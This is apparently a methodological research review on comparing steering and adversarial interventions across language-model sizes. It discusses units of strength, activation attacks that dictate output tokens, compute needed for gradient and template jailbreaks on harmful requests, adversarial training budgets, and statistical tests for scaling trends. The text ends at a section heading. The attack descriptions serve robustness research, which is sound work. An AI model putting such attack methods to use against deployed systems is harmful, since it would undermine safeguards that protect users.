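Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations at layer 1 of GPT-2 small towards different targets and looked for the point at which the final layer's activations changed fastest. They used several kinds of target, including real activations, random points with matching mean and covariance, and synthetic activations built from autoencoder features. They picked the features at random for the simple synthetic activations, and for the structured ones they also matched how often the features are active and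 the angles between them.

They compared the distributions of these points of fastest change to measure how closely each target resembled a real activation. The last two columns give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical.

| Target | Average length at fastest change | Average share of distance | Gap from real, fixed steps | Gap from real, relative steps |
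|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Structured synthetic | 21.7 | 56% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Simple synthetic | 25.7 | 55% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random point | 26.2 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.62 |

With fixed steps, the structured activations resemble real ones much more closely than the simple ones do. With relative steps, the simple ones resemble real ones slightly more closely. Differences in distance to the target explain most of this reversal. Dividing the average lengths by the average shares suggests that the simple synthetic targets were about 46 units away, compared with about 40 for real and structured ones. The model changed at a similar share of the distance to each kind of target, so the change required a longer step toward the simple ones.

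The paper's text says that the structured activations also do better than the simple ones with relative steps, which contradicts the values in its table. Its main conclusion is that real activations are more than arbitrary collections of features, but on this measure the evidence for that depends heavily on the unit. A second experiment gives the conclusion some support without using a target-dependent unit. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation and took fixed steps towards random points. Real activations withstood small perturbations better than both synthetic kinds they tested, including the structured kind.

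## Adversarial attacks: budget, dimension and model size

The result of an adversarial attack depends on two budgets that the researcher usually sets, the limit ε on the size of the perturbation and the number of optimiser steps. A comparison across model sizes needs a unit for each. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) varies both budgets in attacks on three commercial models that read images. Average success rose from 4% to 80% as the limit on each pixel's change rose from 4/255 to 32/255 of the brightness range, and from 29% to 62% as the number of steps rose from 50 to 500.

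### Converting between size limits

A per-coordinate limit of ε restricts how much each coordinate may change, while a length limit of ε restricts the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. An attacker who changes all n coordinates by ε produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε√n.

If a researcher fixes either the per-coordinate limit or the length limit, the other therefore changes with dimension. A per-coordinate limit of 0.01 allows a length of 0.32 at a width of 1,024 and 0.91 at a width of 8,192. A length limit of 1 allows a change of 0.031 in every coordinate at a width of 1,024 and 0.011 at a width of 8,192.

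*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) raises the limit on perturbation length in proportion to √n when comparing images of different sizes. This keeps the ratio of perturbation length to image length constant, as long as a typical pixel is equally bright at every size. A fixed per-pixel limit is therefore a kind of relative strength for images, but a fixed per-coordinate limit is not one in the residual stream, because typical coordinate size differs between models.

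The perturbation's dimension also grows with the number of tokens. If a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length covers a whole text of 100 tokens, an attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can move each token by only a tenth of the limit. A paper should therefore state whether its limit applies to each token or to the whole text.

### Input dimension in image models

Researchers first debated whether vulnerability grows with dimension in image classifiers. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues argued from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the n inputs. Under a per-coordinate limit, the best attack moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The changes all add up, whereas random changes would mostly cancel, and the output moves by

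ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the typical weight size is constant, this sum grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, of typical size 1/√n. The sum is then about ε · n/√n, or ε√n.

If the perturbation's length is limited to ε, the best perturbation points along the weight vector w and moves the output by ε‖w‖. With n weights of size 1/√n, ‖w‖ is about 1 at any dimension, so vulnerability doesn't grow. The √n growth comes from a budget that allows longer perturbations in larger images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove both results for a wide class of untrained networks, though not for those with residual connections. They consider the budget that grows with image size the right one for images, because a constant ratio of perturbation to image could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

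They tested the prediction by enlarging small photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side, copying adjacent pixels so that the larger images contained no new information. Networks with the same number of parameters were equally accurate at every size, but under a fixed per-pixel limit their vulnerability grew with √n. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked examples, weakened this trend and, when strong enough, removed it.

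A network could also treat all four sizes alike by averaging the copied pixels back together. The table compares the predicted change in sensitivity for such a network and an ordinary one as images grow from 32 to 256 pixels per side, which multiplies √n by 8.

| Network | Fixed limit per pixel | Fixed length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rises 8-fold | No change |
| Averages the copies | No change | Falls 8-fold |

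Each network's trend is flat in one unit and steep in the other. The comparison between the networks depends less on the unit, since the averaging network is 8 times less sensitive at the largest size under either limit.

Other researchers, including Gilmer and Shafahi, attributed adversarial vulnerability to the data instead. They showed that robust classification gets harder as dimension grows if the data spread evenly over many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replied that real images don't do this, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution.

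*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) kept the network the same and varied how many coordinates the attacker could alter. If the attacker controls m of n coordinates and ε is the limit on the perturbation, success depends on ε · (m/n) under a per-pixel limit and on ε · √(m/n) under a length limit. When success was plotted against these quantities, the curves for different values of m nearly coincided. An attacker who controls 1% of the coordinates therefore needs a per-pixel limit 100 times as large as one who controls all of them, but a length limit only 10 times as large. Both rules follow from the linear model, so the result supports Goodfellow's kind of explanation.

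The use of relative size goes back at least to Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. For each image, they estimated the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer and divided its length by the length of the image. Their averages for two networks per dataset were:

| Dataset | Coordinates per image | Relative perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.11 and 0.20 |
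| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 0.023 and 0.030 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | about 150,000 | 0.0019 and 0.0027 |

Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relative perturbation shrinks by a factor of about 12. But ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates, so they are about 7 times as long if their pixels are similarly bright. The length of the perturbation itself then shrinks by a factor of only 1.6. (The datasets also differ in their number of classes, 10 and 1,000, so dimension may not explain even this.)

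The quality of the attack also affects the trend. With a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step, the relative perturbation shrank only about threefold between the same two datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues sized this attack to fool the model on 90% of images instead of finding the smallest perturbation for each, which may account for part of the difference.

### How many tokens an attacker can dictate

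Width is a language model's counterpart to image size, so here the question is about model size. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) studied this question in models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The attacker adds a vector to the activations of each of the first a tokens, immediately after the embedding. An optimiser adjusts these vectors to make the model continue the text with a chosen sequence of t random tokens. The attack succeeds only if every token in the sequence is the model's top prediction. Fort varied t and recorded the length at which half the attacks succeeded. This length grew in proportion to the number of attacked tokens:

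t_max = κa

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per attacked token. Dividing the width n by κ gives the number of activation coordinates needed to dictate one output token.

| Pythia model | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| Tokens dictated per attacked token, κ | 24 | 36 | 70 | 128 | 105 |
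| Coordinates needed per dictated token, n/κ | 21 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 24 |

The second row suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, since κ is 4.3 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest. The third row shows no trend. (Fort also gives a κ of 119 for the 1.4B model, from a subset of the experiments, which doesn't change the pattern.)

Fort predicted the flat row from a simple count of bits. An activation with n coordinates, each stored with p bits, contains np bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits. If an attacker needs χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

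χ · κ · log₂V = np

In these models p is 16 and log₂V is about 15.6, so χ is almost equal to n/κ. If χ is the same in every model, κ must grow in proportion to width.

The five Pythia models fit this prediction, but loosely. A straight line fitted to log κ against log n gives κ proportional to n to the power 1.0, with a 95% interval of about ±0.6 on the exponent. That interval excludes a κ that doesn't depend on width, but it includes both exact proportionality and growth with the square root of width.

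The two rows are useful for different purposes. A developer whose system inserts image or document vectors directly into a model's activations needs κ, because an outsider who controls one such vector controls all of its coordinates. A researcher studying whether larger models are inherently easier to manipulate should use n/κ, which corrects for the larger number of coordinates the attacker receives.

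Factors other than width also affect the multiplier. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, two Microsoft models with 1.3 billion parameters each, have the same width as Pythia-1.4B, but their multipliers are 43 and 78 instead of 128, so they need 48 and 26 coordinates per dictated token. The near-constant ratio that Fort emphasises therefore holds within the Pythia family but not across families.

Experiments within one model give better evidence for the role of dimension. Fort let the attacker alter only a random fraction f of the coordinates, or required one perturbation to work for m prompts, each with its own target. In Pythia-1.4B, the dictated length followed κfa/m across twelve combinations. Only the attack changed, so differences in training or architecture can't explain the result.

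Fort also compared activation attacks with replacing input tokens in Pythia-70M. An attacker had to replace about 8 tokens to dictate one output token, so activation attacks were about 200 times as powerful per attacked token. But token replacement was 2.6 times as efficient per bit, because a choice among 50,000 tokens contains far fewer bits than an activation vector.

### An attack without a size limit

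Fort set no limit on the length of the perturbation. The optimiser moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 300 steps at a rate of 0.1 allow a total change of about 30 per coordinate. By the conversion above, that is a length of about 680 in the smallest Pythia model and 1,520 in the largest. The actual perturbations were probably shorter, because steps in opposite directions cancel and an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds.

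The changes may still have been far longer than the embeddings. Meng and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.03 when they matched their random noise to the embeddings of GPT-NeoX, a relative of Pythia. Even a change of 1 per coordinate would be more than 30 times that. After normalisation, the first layer would receive almost nothing of the original token.

If so, Fort measured how much text a freely chosen vector can encode, not how easily a small disturbance can disrupt a model. It would be unsurprising if a wider vector could encode more text. The increase in permitted length probably didn't cause the rise in κ, because normalisation removes most of the effect of extra length once a perturbation is much longer than the embedding.

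The step limit may matter more, because attacks on every model were limited to 300 steps even though those on larger models had to encode longer sequences. The drop in κ from 128 to 105 between the last two models could mean that some searches were unfinished, and running them for longer would test this. Fort suggests size-limited perturbations for future work. Repeating the experiment with several limits on perturbation size, set relative to the embedding norm, would show whether κ still grows when the attacker has to leave most of the original input intact.

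### Budgets in adversarial training

Developers also attack activations to make models more robust. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, an early study of embedding attacks, optimised perturbations without limiting their size. Researchers usually set a limit when they use such attacks for training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) lets each token's embedding move within a distance ε, which avoids a computationally intensive search over possible replacement words. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to hidden layers. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes it as an inner loop that optimises a perturbation to cause bad behaviour, usually with a preset limit on its length, and an outer loop that trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation.

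These limits come in different units. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the mean embedding norm in GPT-2 Small, a rule that would transfer directly to other models. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) compares several norms and magnitudes for embedding perturbations and gets the best results with a per-coordinate limit of 0.0001. The maximum perturbation length under this limit grows with the model's width, so a larger model might need a new search.

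*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies the same length limit, 6.0, to perturbations at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. If the residual norm grew by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, this limit would be half as large relative to the activation at layer 24 as at layer 8. Training would then prepare the model for relatively stronger perturbations in early layers than in late ones.

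*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reuses a length limit chosen for Qwen3-8B in other model families. The paper justifies this by showing that larger limits make the trained model more robust, but with diminishing returns above 1. But a plateau that starts at 1 in one model could start at 10 in a model whose activations are ten times as long. The reused limit could then be too small, which would make the training method seem less effective in that family.

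*DeBERTa* (2020), which introduces a language model for text classification and similar tasks, provides some direct evidence that the unit affects results across sizes. It reports that embedding norms vary between words and between models, and that the variation is greater in models with billions of parameters and makes adversarial training unstable. Normalising the embeddings before perturbing them improved the trained models, and the larger ones improved more. A comparison without normalisation would have understated how much large models can gain from adversarial training.

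Width still matters under a relative limit. Consider a neuron that takes a normalised activation of length √n and applies n weights of typical size 1/√n. The weighted sum is normally about 1 in size. A perturbation of relative strength c that points along the weights changes this sum by c√n. At c = 0.05, the change is 1.6 at a width of 1,024 and 4.5 at a width of 8,192. A random perturbation of the same length would typically change the sum by only 0.05 at either width. Training may alter this scaling, but we can't assume that relative strength is neutral across widths for an optimised attack just because it is a sensible unit for steering.

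None of these training studies seems to test a whole model series under both an absolute and a relative limit, so it is unknown whether a size trend in this kind of robustness would still appear if the unit changed.

### Measuring an attack by its effort

Attacks on text have no perturbation length, so researchers measure the attacker's effort instead. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked Pythia classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion. Their main attack adds ten tokens to a text and uses the model's gradients to improve them step by step.

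At a fixed number of steps, the trend with model size depended on the task. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam detection, it rose as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and on a task about word length it showed no clear trend.

Howe and colleagues also measured effort in two other units, one of which is the number of arithmetic operations. Each attack step runs the target model, so a step takes more operations against a larger model. Larger models always took more operations to attack, even in the Qwen2.5 series, where attacks took similar numbers of steps across model sizes.

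The other unit is the attack's share of the computation used to pretrain the model. For a model with N parameters, processing L tokens per step costs an amount proportional to NL, while pretraining on D tokens costs about 6ND. The share used by S steps is therefore proportional to

S · NL / (6ND) = SL / (6D)

Model size cancels out of this share, and all Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens. For attacks of the same kind on the same texts, the share is therefore the number of steps multiplied by a constant, so both units must show the same trend across Pythia models.

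The number of attack steps and the share of pretraining compute can give different trends in Qwen2.5, whose token counts are not public. Based on the previous generation, Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the 0.5B model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones. The same number of steps is then a 1.7 times larger share of pretraining compute for every model above 0.5B. Measured by share, the larger models would seem 1.7 times harder to attack than the smallest, even if attacks on all of them succeeded after the same number of steps.

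In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation, in trillions of operations, an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared a similar gradient attack with a low-compute attack that inserts the request into ready-made templates.

| Qwen2.5 model | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, computation to 50% success | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
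| Gradient attack, success within 10 steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Template attack, computation to 50% success | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Template attack, success within 10 steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |

As model size rises 15-fold, the required computation rises 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scale protects strongly against gradient attacks but hardly at all against template attacks.

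Much of this contrast comes from differences in compute per step. The totals include a separate 8-billion-parameter model that judges each answer and uses about the same compute whatever the target. By the paper's formulas and average text lengths, a gradient step takes about 5 times as much compute against the 7B model as against the 0.5B model, but a template step takes only 1.1 times as much. Dividing by these factors leaves increases of about 4-fold for the gradient attack and 2.5-fold for the template attack. These estimates are rough because the reported 8.2 for the smallest model is less than the formula gives for a single call to the judge. The success rates after 10 steps still support the conclusion that larger models resist the gradient attack better, but by a much smaller margin than the 20-fold figure implies.

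Measuring adversarial training in computation instead of examples can reverse the ranking of model sizes. Howe and colleagues found that larger models reached a given level of robustness after fewer rounds of training, each with 1,000 examples. But the smaller models needed less computation to reach it, because each example takes more computation to process in a large model. Which size a developer would prefer therefore depends on whether attacked examples or computing power is in shorter supply.

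Their comparison of attackers and defenders is less sensitive to the unit. On the spam task, at every model size they tested, if a developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Expressing both budgets as shares of a model's pretraining computation divides them by the same number, so the effect of doubling stays the same. Comparisons between model sizes at an equal training budget can still change, because an equal share of pretraining means more computation for a larger model.

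## Calibrating and testing a comparison across sizes

A researcher who wants to know whether an intervention has a larger effect in larger models can follow the seven numbered steps below. They are written for steering, where the researcher chooses the strength. Ablation and patching have no strength to sweep, but the researcher can still record how far each replacement moves the activation and carry out the other steps.

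Before starting, the researcher should write down the question, the main unit of strength and the smallest trend that would matter. Someone who picks these after seeing the curves can often find a version of the results that shows a trend.

### 1. Record the norms and check the vectors

For each model, the researcher measures the length of the steering vector and the residual norm at every layer the experiment will test. Converting the results to another unit later requires both measurements. A mean norm far above the median is a sign of outlier tokens.

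A faulty vector can also make a model look hard to steer. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the blogger bamdad tried to make Mistral-7B write more formally and got a flat dose-response curve, probably because the formality vector was noisy. When bamdad recomputed the vector from random subsets of the data, the new versions pointed in different directions, with cosines of −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69. A sentiment vector for the same model was stable, with a cosine of 0.95, and steered normally.

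This check can mislead when the subsets overlap. Two random subsets that each contain 90% of the examples share nine-tenths of their data. For a difference of means, this overlap would give a cosine of about 0.9 even if the examples were pure noise. The figure does not carry over exactly to bamdad's vectors, which came from a different method. Computing one vector from each half of the data is a stricter test.

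The examples used to build a vector should also be consistent with each other. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in the 7B Llama 2 chat model and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. If this consistency falls as models grow, a decline in steering may come from worse vectors rather than from models that are harder to steer.

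### 2. Sweep strength and relative depth

Next, the researcher tests a range of strengths in each model, doubling the strength at each step, at several layers spread over the model's depth. The strengths should run from ones with no visible effect to ones that ruin the text. If the best result lies at the edge of the grid, the grid was too small.

Even models of similar size can need very different ranges of intervention strength. In bamdad's tests, the effect on formality in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at a relative strength of about 0.04 to 0.055. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect kept rising until the text broke down, so the best usable strength was 0.197, the last one that produced coherent text. A grid that started at 0.1 would have missed the peak in Qwen, and one that stopped at 0.05 would have made Llama look hard to steer.

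The best depth also varies. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose layers at 35 to 52% of the depth in two Llama models and Mistral, but at 63 to 70% in Qwen2.5. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) found larger shifts in Qwen models reading hospital notes. Telling the model to act as a certain kind of specialist had its strongest internal effect at 83% depth in an 8-billion-parameter model and at 97% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The layer where activations best distinguished types of disease was at about 85% depth in the smaller model but about 15% in the larger one. A comparison at one fixed depth would miss one of these signals in most of the paper's models.

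It also helps to count how many outputs changed at all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied to Gemma-3-4B a vector length that had steered Qwen3-8B, although the typical difference between disease categories was 667 units long in Gemma and only 18 in Qwen. Only 13 of 1,624 answers changed, compared with 12 for a random vector. With the strength set to 0.55 of Gemma's own feature norm, 118 answers changed, and the share naming the right category rose by 1.2 percentage points (p = 0.08). The first result doesn't show whether Gemma can be steered, because the intervention was too weak to test it. The second intervention was strong enough, but its result was inconclusive.

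### 3. Plot the effect in all three units

The researcher then plots each dose-response curve in each of the three units. If the models keep the same order in all three plots, the choice of unit does not explain that order. The researcher also reports the maximum height of each curve, which does not depend on the unit.

The plots are comparable only over strengths tested in every model. Suppose a study tests relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.8 in two models. The small model has a residual norm of 50 and a feature norm of 6, and the large one has norms of 200 and 54. Measured in feature norms, the tested range is 0.42 to 6.7 in the small model and 0.19 to 3.0 in the large one, so the ranges overlap only from 0.42 to 3.0. Measured in length, they overlap only from 10 to 40. If the overlap excludes either curve's peak, the researcher needs to test more strengths.

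Some methods have no coefficient to convert. Xenos and colleagues compared additive steering with methods that rotate the activation by a set angle or move it part of the way towards a target using a mixing weight. For these methods, researchers can measure how far the activation moved or match the methods by their effect on the output.

### 4. Choose the operating point on held-out items

The researcher picks each model's layer and strength using one set of items and reports the effect on another. Every model should get the same number of candidate settings, because a wider search finds better settings but also more that score well by chance. Tan and colleagues used 40% of their items to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for the final test.

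*How Far Can You Steer?* calibrated steering strength with a limit on side effects. For each behaviour, it first chose the layer where steering was strongest on validation questions. At that layer, it chose the strength with the largest gain among those that kept the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit. The study then fixed these settings and tested them on new questions, without choosing again if one failed.

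The average gain in behaviour was almost the same on the validation questions (0.125) and the new ones (0.124). The limits on side effects were met less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 settings passed on both behaviour and accuracy, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. Some settings may have failed at 1 point only because the confidence intervals were too wide for such a tight limit. A large drop between the validation questions and the new ones means that the search fitted noise.

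*REACT* (2026) uses a pool of examples separate from the test data to match the relative size of the intervention in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to that in an 8-billion-parameter model. The pool contains no test results, so the calibration cannot favour a particular outcome.

### 5. Add random, reversed and fluency controls

**Random directions.** Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector shows how much of the effect any disturbance would cause. One random vector is not enough, because another might give a different baseline. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, though the steering vector still did much better. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors per comparison, and its main standardised effect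 stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever one was subtracted as the baseline.

Random vectors can also show that a model should be left out of the comparison. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), random vectors shorter than 1% of the activation caused large swings in either direction in Gemma-4-31B. The steering vector had a steady effect there, but the study could not compare Gemma-4-31B with the other models without a stable baseline.

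Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested stricter kinds of random direction in Qwen3-14B. They scaled every vector so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. Their steering vector raised the score for truthful over flattering answers by 4.23. The table shows how strong the 320 random vectors of each kind were.

| Kind of random direction | Effect that 95% of them stay below | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the steering vector |
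|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0% |
| Within the eight directions where activations vary most | 3.84 | 8% |
| Steering vector recomputed with random signs | 4.12 | 25% |

For the last kind, they randomly flipped the sign of each example's activation difference before averaging. This is supposed to destroy the concept and keep everything else about the vector, but a quarter of the resulting vectors still pointed roughly the same way as the original. All four random vectors that beat the steering vector had cosines above 0.8 with it. A study that uses this control should therefore report these cosines. It should also report the spread of the random effects, because flipped vectors are as likely to point away from the concept as towards it, so their average effect will be close to zero even when many of the individual effects are large.

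**Reversed direction.** Subtracting the vector should move the behaviour the other way. In *SteerCheck*, subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90, as expected. If adding and subtracting both raise the score, the intervention may only be disrupting the model. This seems to have happened when *How Far Can You Steer?* tested hallucination in free text. The unsteered models scored 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering in either direction raised this to about 2.08.

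**Fluency.** The researcher should measure text quality at every strength and discard settings that ruin it. With the unstable formality vector, bamdad found an apparent effect of 15.6 at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, far above any other, but the text was repetitive nonsense. A fluency check can still miss other damage. The settings that *How Far Can You Steer?* chose under its 3-point limit lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the limit did not cover, by an average of 10 points.

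An average can also hide the fact that some inputs move in the wrong direction. For several behaviours, Tan and colleagues found that almost half of the inputs moved opposite to the intended direction. If that share changes with model size, the average effect will change too, even if the vector moves each input by the same distance.

### Matching by effect

A researcher can avoid choosing a unit by matching the models on a measure other than the outcome of interest, such as the increase in prediction error on ordinary text. The researcher adjusts the strength in each model until this measure reaches a shared target value, fixes those strengths, and only then compares the outcome across models. The resulting intervention is the same whichever unit the search uses, apart from small differences in how the strength varies between tokens.

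Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used this idea for vectors within one model in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. Small additions had a strong effect on Gemma-2-2B in some directions, while other directions needed large ones. They therefore scaled each of 50,000 steering vectors until it raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.5. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Chalnev et al. then recorded how each vector changed the text and used the results to design vectors with fewer side effects.

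For their final comparison of steering methods, they tested a range of strengths instead of relying on the matched strength, and multiplied a score for the target behaviour by a score for coherence. The best products averaged 0.36 for their method, 0.22 for a difference of means and 0.13 for plain autoencoder features.

Matching models of different sizes on added loss equalizes how much steering degrades them, but not the quality of the resulting text. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 without steering and a large one has a loss of 2.0. If steering adds 0.5 to each, the large model's loss rises to 2.5, so it still predicts text better than the small model did without steering.

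Another common side measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from their unsteered values. Luo and colleagues explain what matching on it does. For a small vector of length a in the unit direction u, the divergence κ and the change in the outcome score are approximately

κ ≈ ½ a² · uᵀFu

change in score ≈ a · (u · g)

Here F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction, and g is the gradient of the score, which shows how fast the score rises in each direction. Solving the first equation for a and substituting gives

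change in score ≈ √(2κ) · (u · g) / √(uᵀFu)

The score no longer depends on the vector's length. At a fixed κ, a vector scores well only if it moves the outcome a lot relative to how much it moves the predictions in general. Luo and colleagues want this property when they compare a steering vector with random ones, because a random vector of equal length may disturb the model much less.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also matches interventions on KL divergence, to compare different directions for the same concept. At equal divergence, the direction that best detected truthfulness had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference-of-means direction. Sadeghi and Becker set the target divergence separately for each model and concept, so their results show which direction steers better within a model but not which model is easier to steer.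 They warn that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of a specific task.

Aparin and Gaintseva matched steering methods by their concept score, the cosine between the steered activation and the concept direction. For methods with a single global strength, they searched for the strength at which the average score reached the target. They then compared how well each method changed the behaviour, and how the steered model performed on perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on a knowledge test.

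Two of the methods kept every activation at its original length and reached the same average cosine. One rotated each activation by a fixed angle, and the other added a fixed vector and then rescaled the result. At high strengths, the fixed rotation led to much higher perplexity despite the matched average, because the two methods spread the change differently over tokens.

### When matching removes a real trend

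Matching fails if the side measure is too close to the outcome. In an extreme case, a researcher raises the strength in each model until the target word has a probability of 50%, then reports that steering raises the word to the same probability at every size, which the calibration guaranteed.

Less obvious cases are more dangerous. Suppose a judge lowers its coherence score when text leaves the original topic. A model that is easily steered towards weddings will leave the topic sooner, so its score will fall sooner. Matching models on coherence then partly equalises how much they talk about weddings, which is the outcome being measured.

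Even using added loss on unrelated text as the unit of strength can remove a trend. Suppose that at relative strength c, three models, from smallest to largest, have effects of 4c, 2c and c and added losses of 16c², 4c² and c². Both are smaller in larger models at the same relative strength, but the effect is the square root of the added loss in all three, so models compared at equal added loss show equal effects.

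| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at c = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Added loss at c = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Strength that adds a loss of 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Effect at that strength | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The effect falls by three-quarters as model size increases at equal relative strength, but it is the same in every model at equal added loss. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. For someone who wants to use steering in a product, the second result shows that the control available for a tolerable loss of quality does not change with size. However, matching on added loss hides whether larger models resist interventions. The evidence for that is still in the third row, where the required strength doubles at each step, so a study that matches by effect should always report the strengths it needed.

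The right side measure therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Hold this equal | Matching on this would remove the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much can steering change behaviour at a tolerable cost? | Added loss or KL divergence on unrelated text | Probability of the target behaviour |
| Do larger models respond less to the same proportional change? | Relative strength | Any measured effect, including added loss |
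| How much harm comes with a given change in behaviour? | Score for the behaviour | Added loss or benchmark accuracy |
| Can a model recover from a disturbance? | Quality of its first attempt | Rate of recovery |
| Which component restores a fact after noise? | Damage from the noise | Recovery from that component |

McKenzie and colleagues' calibration, which set the average score of first attempts to 30, fits the fourth row. If a model never reaches the target, the study should report that the required strength is above the highest one tested, rather than leave the model out.

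### 6. Test the trend

In a scaling claim, each model is one observation. Testing 1,000 prompts in each of five models gives a precise effect for each model, but only five points for the trend. Suppose models scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of 2, and a model's effect varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 6. With 24 concepts, the total scatter is √(4 + 36/24) ≈ 2.3. Ten times as many concepts would reduce it only to √(4 + 36/240) ≈ 2.0. This is why an interval from resampling concepts, like the one Wu and colleagues published, can be far too narrow for a claim about model size.

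When models are the sample, the slope's 95% interval extends to either side by

t · s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is again the base-2 logarithm of the parameter count, s is the standard deviation of the points around the fitted line, and t depends on the number of models. The table assumes that each model is twice as large as the one before.

| Models | t | Margin on the slope | Change over the whole series needed for significance |
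|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 9.0 s | 18 s |
| 4 | 4.30 | 1.9 s | 5.8 s |
| 5 | 3.18 | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 8 | 2.45 | 0.38 s | 2.6 s |

With five models, the effect has to change across the series by four times the typical scatter of a single model, s, to be statistically significant. A true slope at this threshold would be significant only a little more than half the time. With three models, almost no trend would be significant. Wider spacing helps, because if each of the five models has four times the parameters of the last instead of twice, the margin of error on the slope per doubling falls from 1.0 s to 0.5 s.

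Even a significant slope describes only one series of separately trained models, which may differ in training data, learning rate, depth and later fine-tuning as well as size. Training several copies of each size would show how much of the scatter comes from chance. Where this is too expensive, the best substitute is to repeat the comparison in a second model family and fit a separate line to it.

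A slope that is not significant does not show that there is no trend. To claim that there is none, the researcher chooses the smallest slope that would matter, m, before the experiment and checks whether the slope's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If the interval extends beyond these limits, the study is inconclusive.

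*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) uses margins set in advance to support a null result about steering, though not about scale. It tried to correct a model's answers to medical questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, nine settings changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 percentage points, against a margin of 2.5. For another version of the method, a formal test showed that the change was within 3 points. The same code could steer refusal, so a broken setup did not cause the null result. A study that finds no effect in some model sizes needs a similar positive control in those models.

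### 7. Report what others need for conversion

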